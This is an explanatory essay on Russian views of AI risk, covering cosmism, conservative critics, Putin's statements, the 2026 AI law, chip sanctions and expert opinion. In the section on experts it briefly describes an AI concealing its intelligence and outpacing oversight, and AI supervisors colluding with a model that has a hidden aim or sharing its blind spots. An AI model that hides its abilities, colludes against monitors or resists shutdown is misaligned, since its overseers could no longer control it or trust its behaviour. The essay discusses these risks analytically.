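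The Izborsky Club is a conservative think tank founded in 2012. It has about 50 members, including academics, clerics and former officers, and the presidential administration has partly funded it. In The Conversation, the political scientist Juliette Faure analyses the November 2020 issue of the club's journal, which covered cosmism and transhumanism. The club's writers describe transhumanism as the final stage of Western individualism, in which people free themselves from human nature by merging with machines. They describe cosmism as a quest to make humanity more spiritual, guided by a literal belief in the resurrection.

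The club calls its programme "technocratic traditionalism", a combination of modern science and religious conservatism under an authoritarian state. Its president, the novelist Aleksandr Prokhanov, speaks of "Cosmism-Leninism" and claims that Lenin's industrial dream grew out of cosmist teaching. The phrase lets Russians admire both the Orthodox empire and the Soviet Union, even though the Bolsheviks imprisoned or shot several of Fedorov's followers.

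The club uses "transhumanism" as a label for much more than AI or immortality. Faure notes that it covers feminism, globalisation and sustainable development as well as Elon Musk. The club's argument against transhumanism is so broad that it gives little guidance on whether a particular machine is dangerous. The argument is directed against Western values and individual choice, and someone could accept all of it while wanting Russia to build the most powerful AI in the world.

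The club has had access to powerful people. Prokhanov showed a film about the "Russian dream" in parliament in 2019, and the club was close to Dmitry Rogozin, who then ran the space agency. In 2014 a Russian strategic bomber was named "Izborsk" in the club's honour. None of this shows that the club influenced any decision about AI. The club also uses Fedorov selectively. His texts give the nationalist reading some support, because he assigned a special role to a Russian Orthodox ruler, but he also wanted armies everywhere to turn their guns on the clouds instead of on one another.

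### Antichrist, liberalism and betrayal

Other Russian conservatives attack the merging of people and machines without relying on cosmism. In a television interview in January 2019, Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, warned that the Antichrist would be a person who controlled humanity through the internet. He was speaking of smartphones and the data they collect, and the danger he described was a human ruler with total surveillance, not a superintelligence escaping human control.

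The nationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin blames liberalism for the wish to replace humanity. In *The Great Awakening vs the Great Reset* (2021), he argues that liberals first freed the individual from church, nation and class, then from sex, and will finally free people from being human. He treats AI and cyborgs as the last step. Dugin considers the wish to replace humanity a disaster even if engineers keep control of what they build, so aligning an AI with its users' intentions would not answer his objection.

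Tatyana Shabaeva comes closer to the Western debate in *Betrayal* (2026), a column for the Russian political website APN. She quotes a 2017 essay in which Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that a merger with machines was probably humanity's best outcome, and that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. She is certain the project will fail, but thinks the attempt is already doing harm, because AI companies have taken creative people's work and governments are remaking schools, courts and armies around the technology.

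She calls it a betrayal that people allowed this to begin. She attacks every state that equates AI with sovereignty, including Russia. Like Turchin, she believes AI developers are taking a grave risk, but she rejects the immortalist hope that the same technology could save anyone.

### Cosmism without Fedorov

Fedorov's ideas, including the duty to earlier generations, have found a more sympathetic religious audience in the United States. Turchin presented his simulation of the dead at a 2019 conference of Mormon transhumanists on the theme "Redeeming Our Dead". Mormons perform rites on behalf of dead ancestors, and the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Alexei Turchin* describes his hopes as close to theirs.

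Much less of it survives in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) by Ben Goertzel, an American researcher who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel took the name from the Russian cosmists, and he predicts that people will merge with technology, create sentient AI and spread to the stars. He also expects science to resurrect the dead eventually, by copying them into the future, but he presents this as one marvel among many. His guiding values are joy, growth and choice, and a person may choose to leave the dead alone, which Fedorov considered the worst thing a descendant could do.

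In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that seven overlapping movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics and now drive the race to build general AI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres use "cosmism" chiefly for the modern version associated with Goertzel.

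Their argument therefore hardly applies to Fedorov, whose plan included everyone. Tsiolkovsky, another Russian cosmist, did support eugenics. The acronym may identify a real link between Goertzel and other AI enthusiasts, but it is not evidence that Fedorov inspired the AI industry.

Goertzel's version of cosmism has also reached Russia. A chapter of his manifesto came out in Russian in 2019, and Ilya Alexandrov lists it among the sources for his defence of cosmism against transhumanism.

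## What do the Russian state and its experts say about the dangers of AI?

Russian officials mostly describe AI as dangerous when the wrong people control it. President Vladimir Putin has warned about foreign monopolies, models that spread foreign values, cyberattacks and the use of AI in war. In autumn 2026 he also said that some systems already make their own decisions, and he called for human control over them. New laws and public funding are meant mainly to make Russia independent of foreign technology. Some Russian experts worry more than the government does about systems that escape human control.

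### What Putin has said since 2017

On 1 September 2017, Putin told schoolchildren in Yaroslavl that AI brought threats that were hard to predict, and that whoever led in it would "become the ruler of the world". People often quote the second remark as a statement of ambition, but in the same answer he said that nobody should have a monopoly on AI and that if Russia took the lead, it would share its knowledge, as it did with nuclear technology.

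Monopoly in AI became one of Putin's regular themes. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* covers a speech at AI Journey, Sberbank's annual conference, in which he promised a more ambitious national strategy to compete with the West. *Russia's securitised approach to AI sovereignty* (Ignatov and Kerimi, 2025) reports that he said in 2023 that AI might come to threaten humanity on a scale comparable to nuclear technology, and that national governments should take the lead in constraining it. This is close to the Western argument about extinction, although the nuclear comparison fits AI as a dangerous weapon as well as it fits AI that nobody controls.

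By November 2025 Putin was more concerned with the content AI systems produce. He said that large language models can influence the opinions of entire nations, and he called Russian models vital to the country's sovereignty (Bryanski, 2025, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*).

In August 2026 the state broadcaster RT ran the headline *Putin said he does not fear threats from AI technologies*. Putin had asked students and young scientists in Novosibirsk what threats AI might create, and one of them replied that he had nothing to be afraid of. Putin smiled and said he had never been afraid of anything. He was joking, so the exchange is weak evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is.

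He was more serious on 1 October at the Valdai Club, a yearly meeting of Russian and foreign specialists in politics and economics. He warned of "digital totalitarianism", which he expected to be as gloomy and inhuman as past totalitarian societies, according to the cybersecurity site SecurityLab in *Dead-end, gloomy and anti-human* (2026). He also feared the "uncontrolled" introduction of AI, by which he meant its careless adoption, into areas that matter for people's moral development. In this warning, someone still controls the algorithms and has tuned them to make everyone alike.

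In the same speech he also said that there were already recorded cases of AI taking decisions "according to its own understanding", in civilian and military settings. The state agency Sputnik quotes this in *Putin: the world still has to learn to coexist with AI* (2026) but gives no examples. He added that algorithms would take on more responsibility as AI spread and that nobody could stop technical progress, and he asked people to think about the consequences of AI's growing autonomy.

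The business newspaper Vedomosti reported that day that Putin saw a growing risk of universal destruction from the development of technology. This is weak evidence that he had AI in mind, because he also discussed nuclear weapons at the meeting.

At AI Journey on 26 November, Putin said that AI had reached a qualitatively different level of autonomy. He said that with the arrival of AI agents, it could become an even more powerful tool (*orudie*) in human hands, for creation or for harm, including in war. The state agency RIA Novosti quoted him correctly, but its headline, *AI could become an even more powerful weapon in human hands* (2026), replaced *orudie* with the similar word *oruzhie*, "weapon".

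He also said that AI multiplies people's mistakes as well as their abilities, and that giving it access to data, systems and resources could create further threats, Vesti reported. According to the business news outlet RBC, he called for human control over what AI agents do. This is his clearest acknowledgement so far that a system may need restraining even when nobody is misusing it. In these reported remarks, he did not consider whether a capable system might resist restraint.

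Most Russians seem to share the wish for human control. In a poll that Lenta, a news site, reported the same day, 80 per cent thought AI should help people with important medical or financial matters but not decide for them. Another 13 per cent would trust it only with simple tasks. The poll measures how much people want to delegate to AI, and even someone who doesn't fear for humanity may refuse to let a program choose their treatment.

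### Who holds the switch?

Putin told the same conference that Russia must never be in a position where someone presses a button "and everything stops working", as Lenta quoted him. Western researchers who worry about superintelligence fear the opposite, that nobody will be able to switch it off. The two concerns are compatible, since Russian operators could have an off switch that foreigners cannot reach. But a government that thinks of shutdown mainly as an enemy's weapon may give less thought to whether its own switch would work.

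The fear of being cut off is based on experience. Since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, sanctions have stopped legal deliveries of chips from Nvidia, the American company whose processors most AI developers use. The official answer is sovereign AI, meaning models that Russians develop and control within the country. At a Kremlin meeting on 10 April 2026, Putin asked for the "most sovereign" products possible. www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that he demanded that Russians carry out the full cycle of developing and training foundation models, the large general models on which other products depend, without relying on foreign algorithm libraries. This condition is strict because developers nearly everywhere use such libraries, the ready-made software for building and training models, and the most popular ones began in American companies.

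Russia is much further from independence in hardware. Ignatov and Kerimi call its production of electronic components negligible by world standards, and note that Russian firms that design processors have had most of them made abroad, for example by TSMC in Taiwan. When they wrote, in early 2025, Russia had six of the world's 500 fastest listed supercomputers. The fastest of the six, which Yandex had named after Alexey Chervonenkis, a Soviet pioneer of statistical learning, ranked 75th.

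T-invariant, an independent outlet that covers Russian science, gives two examples of how Russian institutions obtain processors in *"Sovereign" AI on Chinese Chips*. Moscow State University started up MSU-270, a supercomputer for AI, in 2024. T-invariant reports that the supercomputer's builders bought Nvidia chips through a Chinese company. The tender documents listed the parts under an invented brand, "Solar Peak", but their specifications matched Nvidia products. VTB, a large state-controlled bank, began installing Chinese graphics processors in March 2026 and says they work well.

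An engineer told T-invariant that running an existing model on Chinese processors is quite feasible, but that creating a new one is much harder because of the software. Sovereign AI requires creating new models. The engineer is anonymous, and VTB has an interest in praising the processors it bought, but their accounts are compatible, because the bank was describing the use of models and the engineer's doubts were about training them. For now, Russia has reduced its dependence on the United States partly by depending more on China. The Russian government may still consider this worthwhile, since a friendly supplier is less likely to cut it off.

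Russia is also short of specialists. Its digital ministry estimated that at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and only 10,000 came back, though Ignatov and Kerimi also cite much lower estimates. The new AI faculty at Moscow State University, which opened in April 2026, planned to admit 72 students in its first year.

### Whose values does a model teach?

Putin said in November that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of users, according to the parliament's newspaper *Parlamentskaya Gazeta*. Sergei Glazyev, the secretary of the Union State that links Russia and Belarus, had used the same argument in 2025 to support a joint AI system based on "traditional values". He says in The Moscow Times' *Russia and Belarus to Develop AI Rooted in 'Traditional Values'* that young people are vulnerable to manipulation by American and Chinese models, and that one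 prominent chatbot had glorified fascism. He did not name the chatbot, but Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had praised Hitler in public posts that same month.

This concern is partly reasonable. Developers shape a model's answers, and a country whose citizens all ask a foreign company's model about history has some cause to worry. But the developers of a domestic model have the same power over its users. The Moscow Times also reports a Ghent University study that compared 14 leading models, including Chinese ones, and found the most political censorship in two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat. They regularly declined to discuss sensitive subjects or told users to look elsewhere. Refusing to answer is different from persuading people of something false, but it limits what they can learn.

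Putin's warning about digital totalitarianism therefore applies to Russia too, although Russian officials have directed it at other countries. If the danger is that someone tunes the algorithms to make everyone think alike, it does not matter whether that person is in California or Moscow.

### What the law and the plan of 2026 require

In July 2026 Putin signed a law to support AI development. According to SecurityLab, the law's principles are technological independence, safety and respect for traditional Russian spiritual and moral values. The law also introduces two legal terms for large foundation models, "sovereign" and "national". It therefore directly addresses the two dangers that officials mention most, foreign dominance and the loss of values.

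The other main document is a national plan for adopting AI, which Putin ordered in April. AI is supposed to be in use in every major area of life by 2030, including manufacturing, energy, public administration and education. Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026) reports that officials and the heads of Russian IT companies had met to discuss how to speed this up. Putin said at the time that regulation must not slow the technology down. In November he repeated that Russia should protect itself without "excessive bans".

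As SecurityLab summarises them, neither document requires developers to test a model for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents or keep a reliable way of shutting a system down. The safety principle could later support such rules, but by itself it sets no tests for engineers to run or requirements for inspectors to check. A plan that measures success by adoption also discourages caution, because a ministry that delays an unreliable system will miss its target.

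An earlier draft of the law went further. In December 2025, Yulia Tseshkovskaya of PIR Center, a Moscow research organisation known for its work on nuclear weapons, said the draft would require high-risk systems to be registered and make misuse a criminal offence. With registration, the state would at least know where the riskiest systems are. Criminal liability would deter people from using AI to attack others, but would do little about a system that acted against everyone's wishes, including its owner's. SecurityLab mentions neither measure in its account of the signed law.

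Ignatov and Kerimi also mention a July 2024 law that required AI developers to insure against harm their products might cause. Insurance works for cases such as a delivery robot injuring a pedestrian, but it pays out after the event, so it cannot help with a disaster from which nobody recovers.

Putin may have opened the way to stricter rules in November when he said, as RT quoted him, that Russia must itself define the requirements for the "safety, quality and behaviour" of its foundation models. Requirements for "behaviour" would reduce the risk of losing control if inspectors tested whether a model deceives its operators or copies itself to another computer. But inspectors could instead test whether it gives the official account of the war in Ukraine, which would not reduce that risk.

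Russia's spending on AI is hard to measure. Ignatov and Kerimi cite 5.2 billion roubles for AI projects in 2024 and 1.145 trillion for the federal AI programme in 2025. The second figure is 220 times the first, so they almost certainly cover different things, and neither is a reliable total. The trend is clearer. Military spending, which includes some defence-related AI, was due to rise by a quarter in 2025, to 13.5 trillion roubles. Funds for applied civilian research were to fall from 458 billion roubles in 2024 to 260 billion in 2026.

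The state also intends to build more power stations for AI. *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that Putin said in 2025 that nuclear energy would allow computing power to expand steadily. A year later he told the same conference that AI needed enormous investment with no guaranteed return, according to the trade publisher Open Systems. He said the purpose was to overcome Russia's shortage of workers and strengthen the country. None of these reports mentions a budget for research on alignment or control.

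### Cyberattacks and autonomous weapons

Officials currently treat attacks by people using AI as the most urgent danger. In October the newspaper *Izvestia* reported on plans to counter the "weaponisation of artificial intelligence" and strengthen Russia's digital sovereignty. In November Putin said that specialists were calling the previous month "black October" because of a sharp rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had also noticed a marked increase since September. The agency thought that good ordinary security would stop nearly all of these attacks, so they are a poor guide to what a superintelligence might do.

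Russia's diplomacy on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, is more cautious than Putin's speeches. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution arranging further talks on these weapons. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Russia had also opposed the Assembly's first resolution on the subject a year earlier.

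Russian diplomats argue that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and that any talks should take place in the Geneva group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Russia accepts that people must remain responsible for the use of force, but wants each state to decide what form human control should take. One practical argument for the Geneva group is that the main military powers take part in it. The group also works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a binding rule.

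Russia took a similar line in July 2023, when the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned whether the Council should discuss the subject and preferred expert discussions that might take years. Ignatov and Kerimi find that, on digital questions more broadly, Russia wants governments to make the rules and rejects arrangements that give companies and civic groups a comparable role.

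RT quoted Putin's call at Valdai for timely rules on AI "in the interests of all humanity", which is hard to reconcile with these votes. If AI already makes military decisions by its own understanding, weapons would be an obvious place for such rules to start. A Russian official could answer that a country at war should not accept limits that its enemies may secretly ignore, and nobody has a good way to inspect the software inside a drone. That is a serious objection to a treaty with weak verification, but it hardly justifies voting against more talks.

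### Experts who take loss of control seriously

PIR Center's *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of International Security* (2025) summarises a seminar the center held in December 2025 with MGIMO, the foreign ministry's university. Tseshkovskaya, the main speaker, divided expert opinion into "doomers", who expect a catastrophe, centrists, who want controlled development, and optimists, who think the fears are exaggerated. She was describing the international debate, so her division does not show how many Russians belong to each group.

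She also set out much of the Western argument herself, including unintended goals and the unsolved problem of alignment. She stressed that a system might hide that it had become more intelligent than people, then improve itself too fast for anyone to intervene. Few people this close to Russian foreign policy circles have made the case as fully in public.

At the end of her talk she said that states able to build AI thoroughly into their government and defence would gain major strategic advantages. The hope of such an advantage gives states a reason to hurry, which is in tension with the rest of her talk. When a student asked whether AI might replace military officers, she said she thought complete replacement was unlikely for decades and added that Russia was still working on basic technology and computing capacity.

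Another student asked whether Russia had a debate like the Western one. Tseshkovskaya replied that it did, but that it was "more closed". Much of it took place inside the AI Alliance, an association of large technology firms that includes Sber and Yandex, and Russian developers spoke in public less often. This may explain why so few Russian names appear in press reports about AI risk. It also means that the firms that would have to obey the rules have a large part in discussing them, and few outsiders hear the discussion.

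Gennady Krasnikov, the president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, is the most senior Russian scientist to have discussed the dangers of AI recently. In September 2026 he told Sputnik that people would find AI harder and harder to control. He proposed building models so that one AI controls another, "and perhaps a third", according to Sputnik's Serbian service. He also wanted rules for developing machine-learning methods and a careful search for weaknesses in the software that language models rely on.

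Krasnikov's idea is attractive because a program can read millions of another program's actions and a person cannot. Suppose that each supervising model misses one dangerous action in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, two supervisors will both miss only one action in a hundred, and three will all miss only one in a thousand. But models that learned from similar texts by similar methods may all overlook the same trick, in which case three supervisors are no better than one.

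At the PIR Center seminar, a student had already suggested that several AI agents might restrain one another. Tseshkovskaya answered with Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that if one agent developed a dangerous hidden aim, the other agents might notice it when people did not, and decide to cooperate with that agent. People would therefore have to establish that Krasnikov's supervisors were reliable before relying on them. Automated supervision is probably necessary as AI systems do more work, but it cannot replace an understanding of what the supervisor itself is trying to do.

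His proposal also partly conflicts with a strict policy of sovereign AI, because supervisors with different origins are less likely to share a weakness, so a Russian model might be safer with a foreign one checking it. Krasnikov would favor domestic companies but is willing to use the best foreign models if they are secure and give correct results. That is a looser standard than the full domestic cycle Putin asked for in April.

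### Do the warnings serve control at home?

Ignatov and Kerimi explain Russian policy with securitisation theory, which studies how governments turn an ordinary issue into a matter of security. A government first argues that something valuable is under threat, then demands extraordinary measures, and finally uses the threat to justify breaking its normal rules. Ignatov and Kerimi looked at eight things a country needs to have its own AI, such as data, computing power, electricity and regulation. They concluded that by early 2025 Russian leaders already treated most of these as security matters. The exceptions were the governance of algorithms and the regulation of AI, which they expected to become security matters too.

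In their account, the Federal Security Service (FSB) and the communications regulator Roskomnadzor have more influence over AI than their basic duties require. The national AI strategy describes AI as a possible means of spreading "prohibited information". They expect more state control over innovation and less room for anyone outside the state. Ignatov works at the presidential academy that trains Russian officials, so this view is hard to dismiss as that of hostile outsiders.

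Their forecast for regulation has come only partly true. As they predicted, the law of July 2026 makes independence, safety and values central, but its purpose is to support development, and Putin keeps telling officials not to ban too much. He wants firms to build AI quickly and the state to decide who builds it. They also have less evidence for the last stage of the theory, the breaking of rules. For that they rely mainly on reports in independent media that companies such as VK, the largest Russian social network, have given users' data to the security services after just a phone call.

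T-invariant's criticism is harsher. The outlet reports that Katerina Tikhonova, Putin's daughter, heads the AI institute at Moscow State University and oversees a large share of Russian AI research and teaching. Its sources say that only a small circle may use the MSU-270 supercomputer, and that even the university's computing centre, whose staff built the earlier supercomputers there, has no access. The outlet also reports that the FSB controls the vetting of all civilian research, more strictly than in Soviet times. Most of the sources are anonymous, as people who describe secret arrangements in Russia usually have to be, and the comparison with the Soviet Union is hard to check.

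The state can give honest reasons for much of this. Foreign governments have cut off its supply of chips, attackers use AI, and foreign companies decide what their models will say. Even a government with no wish to censor would want secure computers and some models of its own. These reasons do not explain why Russian models avoid political questions, or why a university should keep its own specialists away from a supercomputer. Domestic control is a better explanation for those measures.

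Secrecy also hinders safety research. To find out whether a model hides its abilities or resists shutdown, researchers need access to it, enough computing power to run experiments and the freedom to publish unwelcome findings. If a developer must clear every result with the FSB, other researchers may never hear about the dangerous flaws it finds.

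## How much do the older traditions explain Russian views of AI today?

Cosmism and Soviet cybernetics explain only a small part of what Russians now think about AI. The table compares the two traditions with three present-day groups on their views of control, immortality and machine minds.

| Group | Control | Immortality | Machine minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmists | Humanity should govern nature | A duty to the dead for Fedorov; already true of atoms for Tsiolkovsky | Almost never discussed |
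| Soviet cyberneticians | Feedback can run machines and economies | Not a research aim | Usually only a tool; possible in principle for Kolmogorov |
| Russian AI-risk researchers | People could lose it to AI | A goal for some, such as Turchin | Dangerous if capable, conscious or not |
| Nationalist cosmists | A strong state should direct technology | A religious promise of resurrection | Merging with machines is a Western error |
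| The state | Russians must control their own AI | No part of AI policy | A tool that needs human supervision |

Every group cares about control, but each wants to control something different. Nikolai Fedorov wanted a united humanity to direct the weather, Viktor Glushkov wanted planners to see every factory's stocks, and Vladimir Putin wants Russian systems that no foreigner can switch off. The cosmists wrote least about machine minds, the theme closest to AI.

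### The case for continuity

Similar ideas are poor evidence of influence, because people who face the same problem often reach the same answer. The evidence is stronger if later thinkers cited the earlier ones, studied under their pupils, worked in institutions they founded, or named them as a motive. The dates of these links matter too, since people may discover a famous predecessor after they have formed their views.

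The best case for continuity starts with the ambition to transform the world through knowledge. Terbish argues that cosmism and Soviet ideology came from one Russian tradition, rooted in the nineteenth-century Slavophiles, who believed that Russia had its own path. This tradition mixed science with religion and gave Russia a mission for all humanity. Terbish adds that *nauka*, the Russian word for science, can cover any authoritative teaching, so people could describe both a doctrine of resurrection and a theory of communism as scientific.

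Some people within the Russian state did take up cosmist ideas. Alexey Savin, a general who ran a secret military unit on paranormal phenomena from 1989 to 2003, read Vernadsky and developed a doctrine he called "noocosmology", according to The Conversation. In 2019 Valery Zorkin, president of the Constitutional Court, called for "universal salvation" in a speech that quoted the philosopher Arseny Gulyga. Gulyga connects the speech to Fedorov, whose works he had edited with Svetlana Semenova for a 1982 edition. In a 2012 television programme, Net-Film's *Russian space № 15*, the space agency's own studio presented cosmism as the foundation of Russia's breakthrough in space.

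Jonathan Ratcliffe, writing in The Latecomer, therefore goes too far when he denies in *Uncommon Tasks* that cosmism has any influence on current Russian politics. But none of these examples concerns a decision about AI.

### An invented tradition

Hagemeister calls Russian cosmism a typical "invention of a tradition", a recent creation that its supporters present as old. In his account, it originated in the late Soviet period and then contributed to nationalist arguments about Russian identity. Later readers took similarities between earlier writers for signs of a shared movement. One biographer of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky placed him in a circle of Fedorov's disciples with Vernadsky and Valerian Muravyov, but Hagemeister says no such circle existed.

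It is also doubtful that Cosmism was distinctively Russian. Tsiolkovsky apparently took his belief in living atoms partly from the German thinkers Ernst Haeckel and Gustav Fechner. He also drew on Theosophy, an international occult movement whose second most important Russian centre was his home town, Kaluga. Other countries had mystical rocket pioneers as well. Max Valier, who built rocket engines in Germany, published an occult theory of the universe, and the American John Parsons led a magical order.

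The belief that Tsiolkovsky was Fedorov's pupil comes partly from a small change of wording. In an autobiography published in 1939, after his death, Tsiolkovsky says that he "met" Fedorov in a Moscow library as a teenager. Siddiqi checked the handwritten original and found that Tsiolkovsky had written only that he "noticed" him. Later writers inferred a friendship from the published sentence, and The Latecomer's essay still calls Tsiolkovsky one of Fedorov's students. Tsiolkovsky himself credited the novelist Jules Verne with giving him the idea of using rockets to explore space.

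Siddiqi also examined what motivated the people who built the Soviet space programme. Sergei Korolev, who led the work on Sputnik, and Valentin Glushko, who designed rocket engines, had read Yakov Perelman's popular science. Hundreds of memoirs of the programme came out in the 1990s, when their writers were free to criticise the Soviet state, and Siddiqi reports that none contains any hint of a mystical motive. His earlier essay *Imagining the Cosmos* (2008) had treated cosmism as one of two sources of Russian enthusiasm for space travel, but by 2016 he had found no evidence that even the leading enthusiasts of the 1920s took inspiration from Fedorov.

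Hagemeister thinks esoteric beliefs drove Tsiolkovsky's research, which became a basis of the Soviet space programme. Siddiqi accepts that Tsiolkovsky was a mystic but thinks claims about cosmism's influence on the programme are greatly exaggerated. Both can be right, because engineers could use Tsiolkovsky's equations without sharing his reasons for writing them. If cosmists' influence is so hard to find even in space travel, which they wrote a great deal about, a claim that they shaped Russian views of AI needs stronger evidence than a resemblance between the ideas.

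### From cosmism to cybernetics

Palladium's *A New Cosmist Moment* claims that systems theory, a field closely related to cybernetics, owes something to Fedorov. The history of Soviet cybernetics gives this little support. Anatoly Kitov learned cybernetics from Norbert Wiener's book, and the 1955 article that made the subject respectable quoted Wiener. Fedorov's works were also hard to find. His disciples printed only 480 copies of the first volume, and the first mass edition came out in 1982, the year Glushkov died.

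Nikita Moiseev is a better link between Cosmism and cybernetics, since he built on Vernadsky's idea of the noosphere. But Siddiqi thinks Vernadsky had probably never heard of Fedorov, so Moiseev's use of Vernadsky's idea does not connect cybernetics with Fedorov's common task. Soviet AI researchers also borrowed from foreign fiction. Dmitry Pospelov and Veniamin Pushkin called their proposed problem-solving machine a *giromat*, a word that Kirtchik traces to a 1955 novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem.

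### From cosmism to Russian transhumanism

The evidence of the older traditions' influence is much better for transhumanism. Alexey Turchin cites Fedorov and takes from him the duty to resurrect everyone, and Valeria Pride of the cryonics company KrioRus quotes Fedorov's goal as her own. Semenova's long-running seminar on Fedorov kept his ideas in circulation while the transhumanists were organising.

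Fedorov helps explain whom some Russian transhumanists hope to save, but not why they think AI is dangerous. The Russian transhumanists also relied heavily on Western philosophers and on the example of American cryonics. Without Fedorov, Turchin could still have wanted to live forever and feared that AI would prevent it, but he would have had less reason to want a superintelligence to resurrect everyone who has ever died.

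### From cybernetics to AI policy

Soviet AI researchers founded the Soviet Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1989, with Dmitry Pospelov as president, and it later became the Russian association. They may also have passed on an attitude toward AI. *Artificial Intelligence as a Culturological Problem* (Zaitsev, 2018) contrasts two views of AI in modern culture. One assumes AI is superior to the human mind and encourages fears of a "techno-apocalypse", while the other grew out of the Soviet project for an information society.

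When Putin called AI a tool in human hands, he sounded like the Soviet writers who said that computers only assist human thought. But the American computer scientist Robert Fano said much the same in 1964, and any government that wants to use AI and remain in charge could easily hold this view. Showing that Putin's view is a Soviet inheritance would require evidence that he or his advisers learned it from Soviet cyberneticians.

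The methods have changed as well. Glushkov wanted a network to calculate and correct an economic plan, while the plan Putin ordered in 2026 is meant to spread AI through the economy and public services. Today's systems learn from examples, as in the theory of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, whom the official Soviet AI programme left out. Russian AI today therefore owes more to work the programme did not count as AI than to the programme.

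### Was there a national way of thinking about AI?

In a 2011 essay, Slava Gerovitch attributed the difference between Soviet and American definitions of AI to cultural metaphors. Olessia Kirtchik summarises his explanation and disputes it. Gerovitch argued that Americans understood freedom as choice, and so pictured thinking as choosing between given paths, while Russian culture valued creativity and had a "contempt for freedom of choice". This would explain why Pospelov and Pushkin wanted a machine that would work out the paths for itself.

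Kirtchik objects that Soviet writers contrasted creativity with mechanical routine, not with freedom of choice. She puts more weight on institutions and the economy. Control theory was central to the field, and Germogen Pospelov needed political support for it, as well as a way to distinguish it from rival programmes such as economic cybernetics. The planned economy was also working badly. A programme for managing ports and factories met all these needs. Kirtchik also gives ideas a role, crediting Marxism and noting the lasting influence of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that children learn to think through social activity.

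Gerovitch's explanation does not easily account for the variety of Soviet research. The same culture produced the chess program Kaissa, which won by searching through given moves, and Mikhail Botvinnik's attempt to imitate a chess master. It also produced a theory of control without a centre. Every winter from 1961 to 1970, scientists met at Komarovo, near Leningrad, to discuss systems too complex for anyone to describe fully. They drew on the work of the mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin, who studied simple automata that tend to repeat an action when rewarded and change it when penalised. A group of these automata can learn to work together without any of them giving orders.

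Dmitry Pospelov later co-wrote a popular book on the subject, *The Orchestra Plays without a Conductor*. When applied to management, the idea contradicted the Soviet belief in central control, which suggests that researchers were not simply giving the planners what they wanted. This is still compatible with Kirtchik's broader argument, because the failures of central planning gave researchers a reason to look for alternatives.

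Comparison with the United States also weakens the cultural explanation. Babintseva's *Learning With Machines* finds that both countries treated the mind as an economic resource that computers could develop. Psychologists in both began to study thinking with methods from information theory and computer science, the Americans in the 1950s and the Soviets about a decade later. Their styles did differ. At a 1975 international AI conference in Tbilisi, attended by more than 100 Americans, a Soviet participant complained that the American papers lacked theory but conceded that they were effective. Differences in computers, money and links with industry could explain much of that contrast.

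Kirtchik's institutional explanation fits later developments better than the cultural one. An approach that depended on Soviet institutions should have faded with them, while a deep cultural preference should have survived. Kirtchik finds that Soviet researchers began to move from control systems towards more general "intelligent systems" after 1987. Sber and Yandex now build large language models, as American companies do.

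### Translations, chips, war and censorship

Translated English texts best explain the views of Russian AI-risk researchers. Turchin started from the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the Moscow rationalists started from Yudkowsky's. Russians could read Wiener's and Lem's warnings in the 1960s and could have built much of the argument about AI risk from them, but no movement formed around that argument until the translated texts arrived.

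Sanctions and the chip shortage explain why the state is in a hurry, but not why it first wanted its own AI. Putin warned against a monopoly in AI in 2017, five years before legal deliveries of Nvidia chips stopped. France and India, which face no such sanctions, also want national models. The shortage also limits what Russia can achieve. In 2026 Florence Ertel, a researcher on a University of Passau project about AI in authoritarian states, described a gap between Russia's AI ambitions and its capabilities.

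The war explains who is missing from the Russian debate better than the older traditions do. It drove organisers abroad, although some people were already planning to leave for foreign research jobs. It has also given officials a more immediate reason to think of AI as a weapon.

The state's wish to control information explains some things that sanctions and the war don't explain well, such as why Russian models avoid sensitive political subjects. Anna Ryzhova, who works with Ertel, finds that the state governs language models from abroad mainly by controlling infrastructure, and less by direct censorship. She links this approach to the ways Russians get around the restrictions. She also argues that AI ethics lets Russia claim world leadership without having the best technology. If she is right, official warnings about AI may serve Russia's prestige even when officials believe them.

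These findings are early, and a project called "Authoritarian AI" was likely to look for control. But they are consistent with the Ghent University study's findings on censorship in Russian models. The wish to control information and the fear of depending on other countries explain more of state policy than cosmism or cybernetics does. Cosmism mainly gives some nationalists a distinctively Russian way to express aims they would probably have anyway.

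### Fedorov and longtermism

Longtermism is the view that people today should give great weight to the distant future, because most people who will ever live may still be unborn. The Latecomer's essay compares Fedorov with the philosopher William MacAskill, who defends this view in *What We Owe the Future*. Both men believe in large duties to other generations and see a moral case for settling space. Both also think humanity can avoid catastrophe, which for Fedorov meant the Last Judgement and for MacAskill means extinction.

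Ratcliffe suggests that Fedorov and MacAskill both inherited their hopes from Christianity, but he does not show that MacAskill took anything from Fedorov. Resemblance alone does not make MacAskill, a British philosopher, a cosmist. The comparison is useful mainly for showing how people can reach similar conclusions for different reasons.

Fedorov believed that the living owe a debt to the dead, as particular people who gave life to others. MacAskill's main concern is the unborn, who have not given anyone anything yet. Which of them will ever exist also depends partly on what people do now. MacAskill appeals instead to the amount of good at stake, arguing that if people are happy, a civilisation that lasts twice as long or is twice as large is "twice as good".

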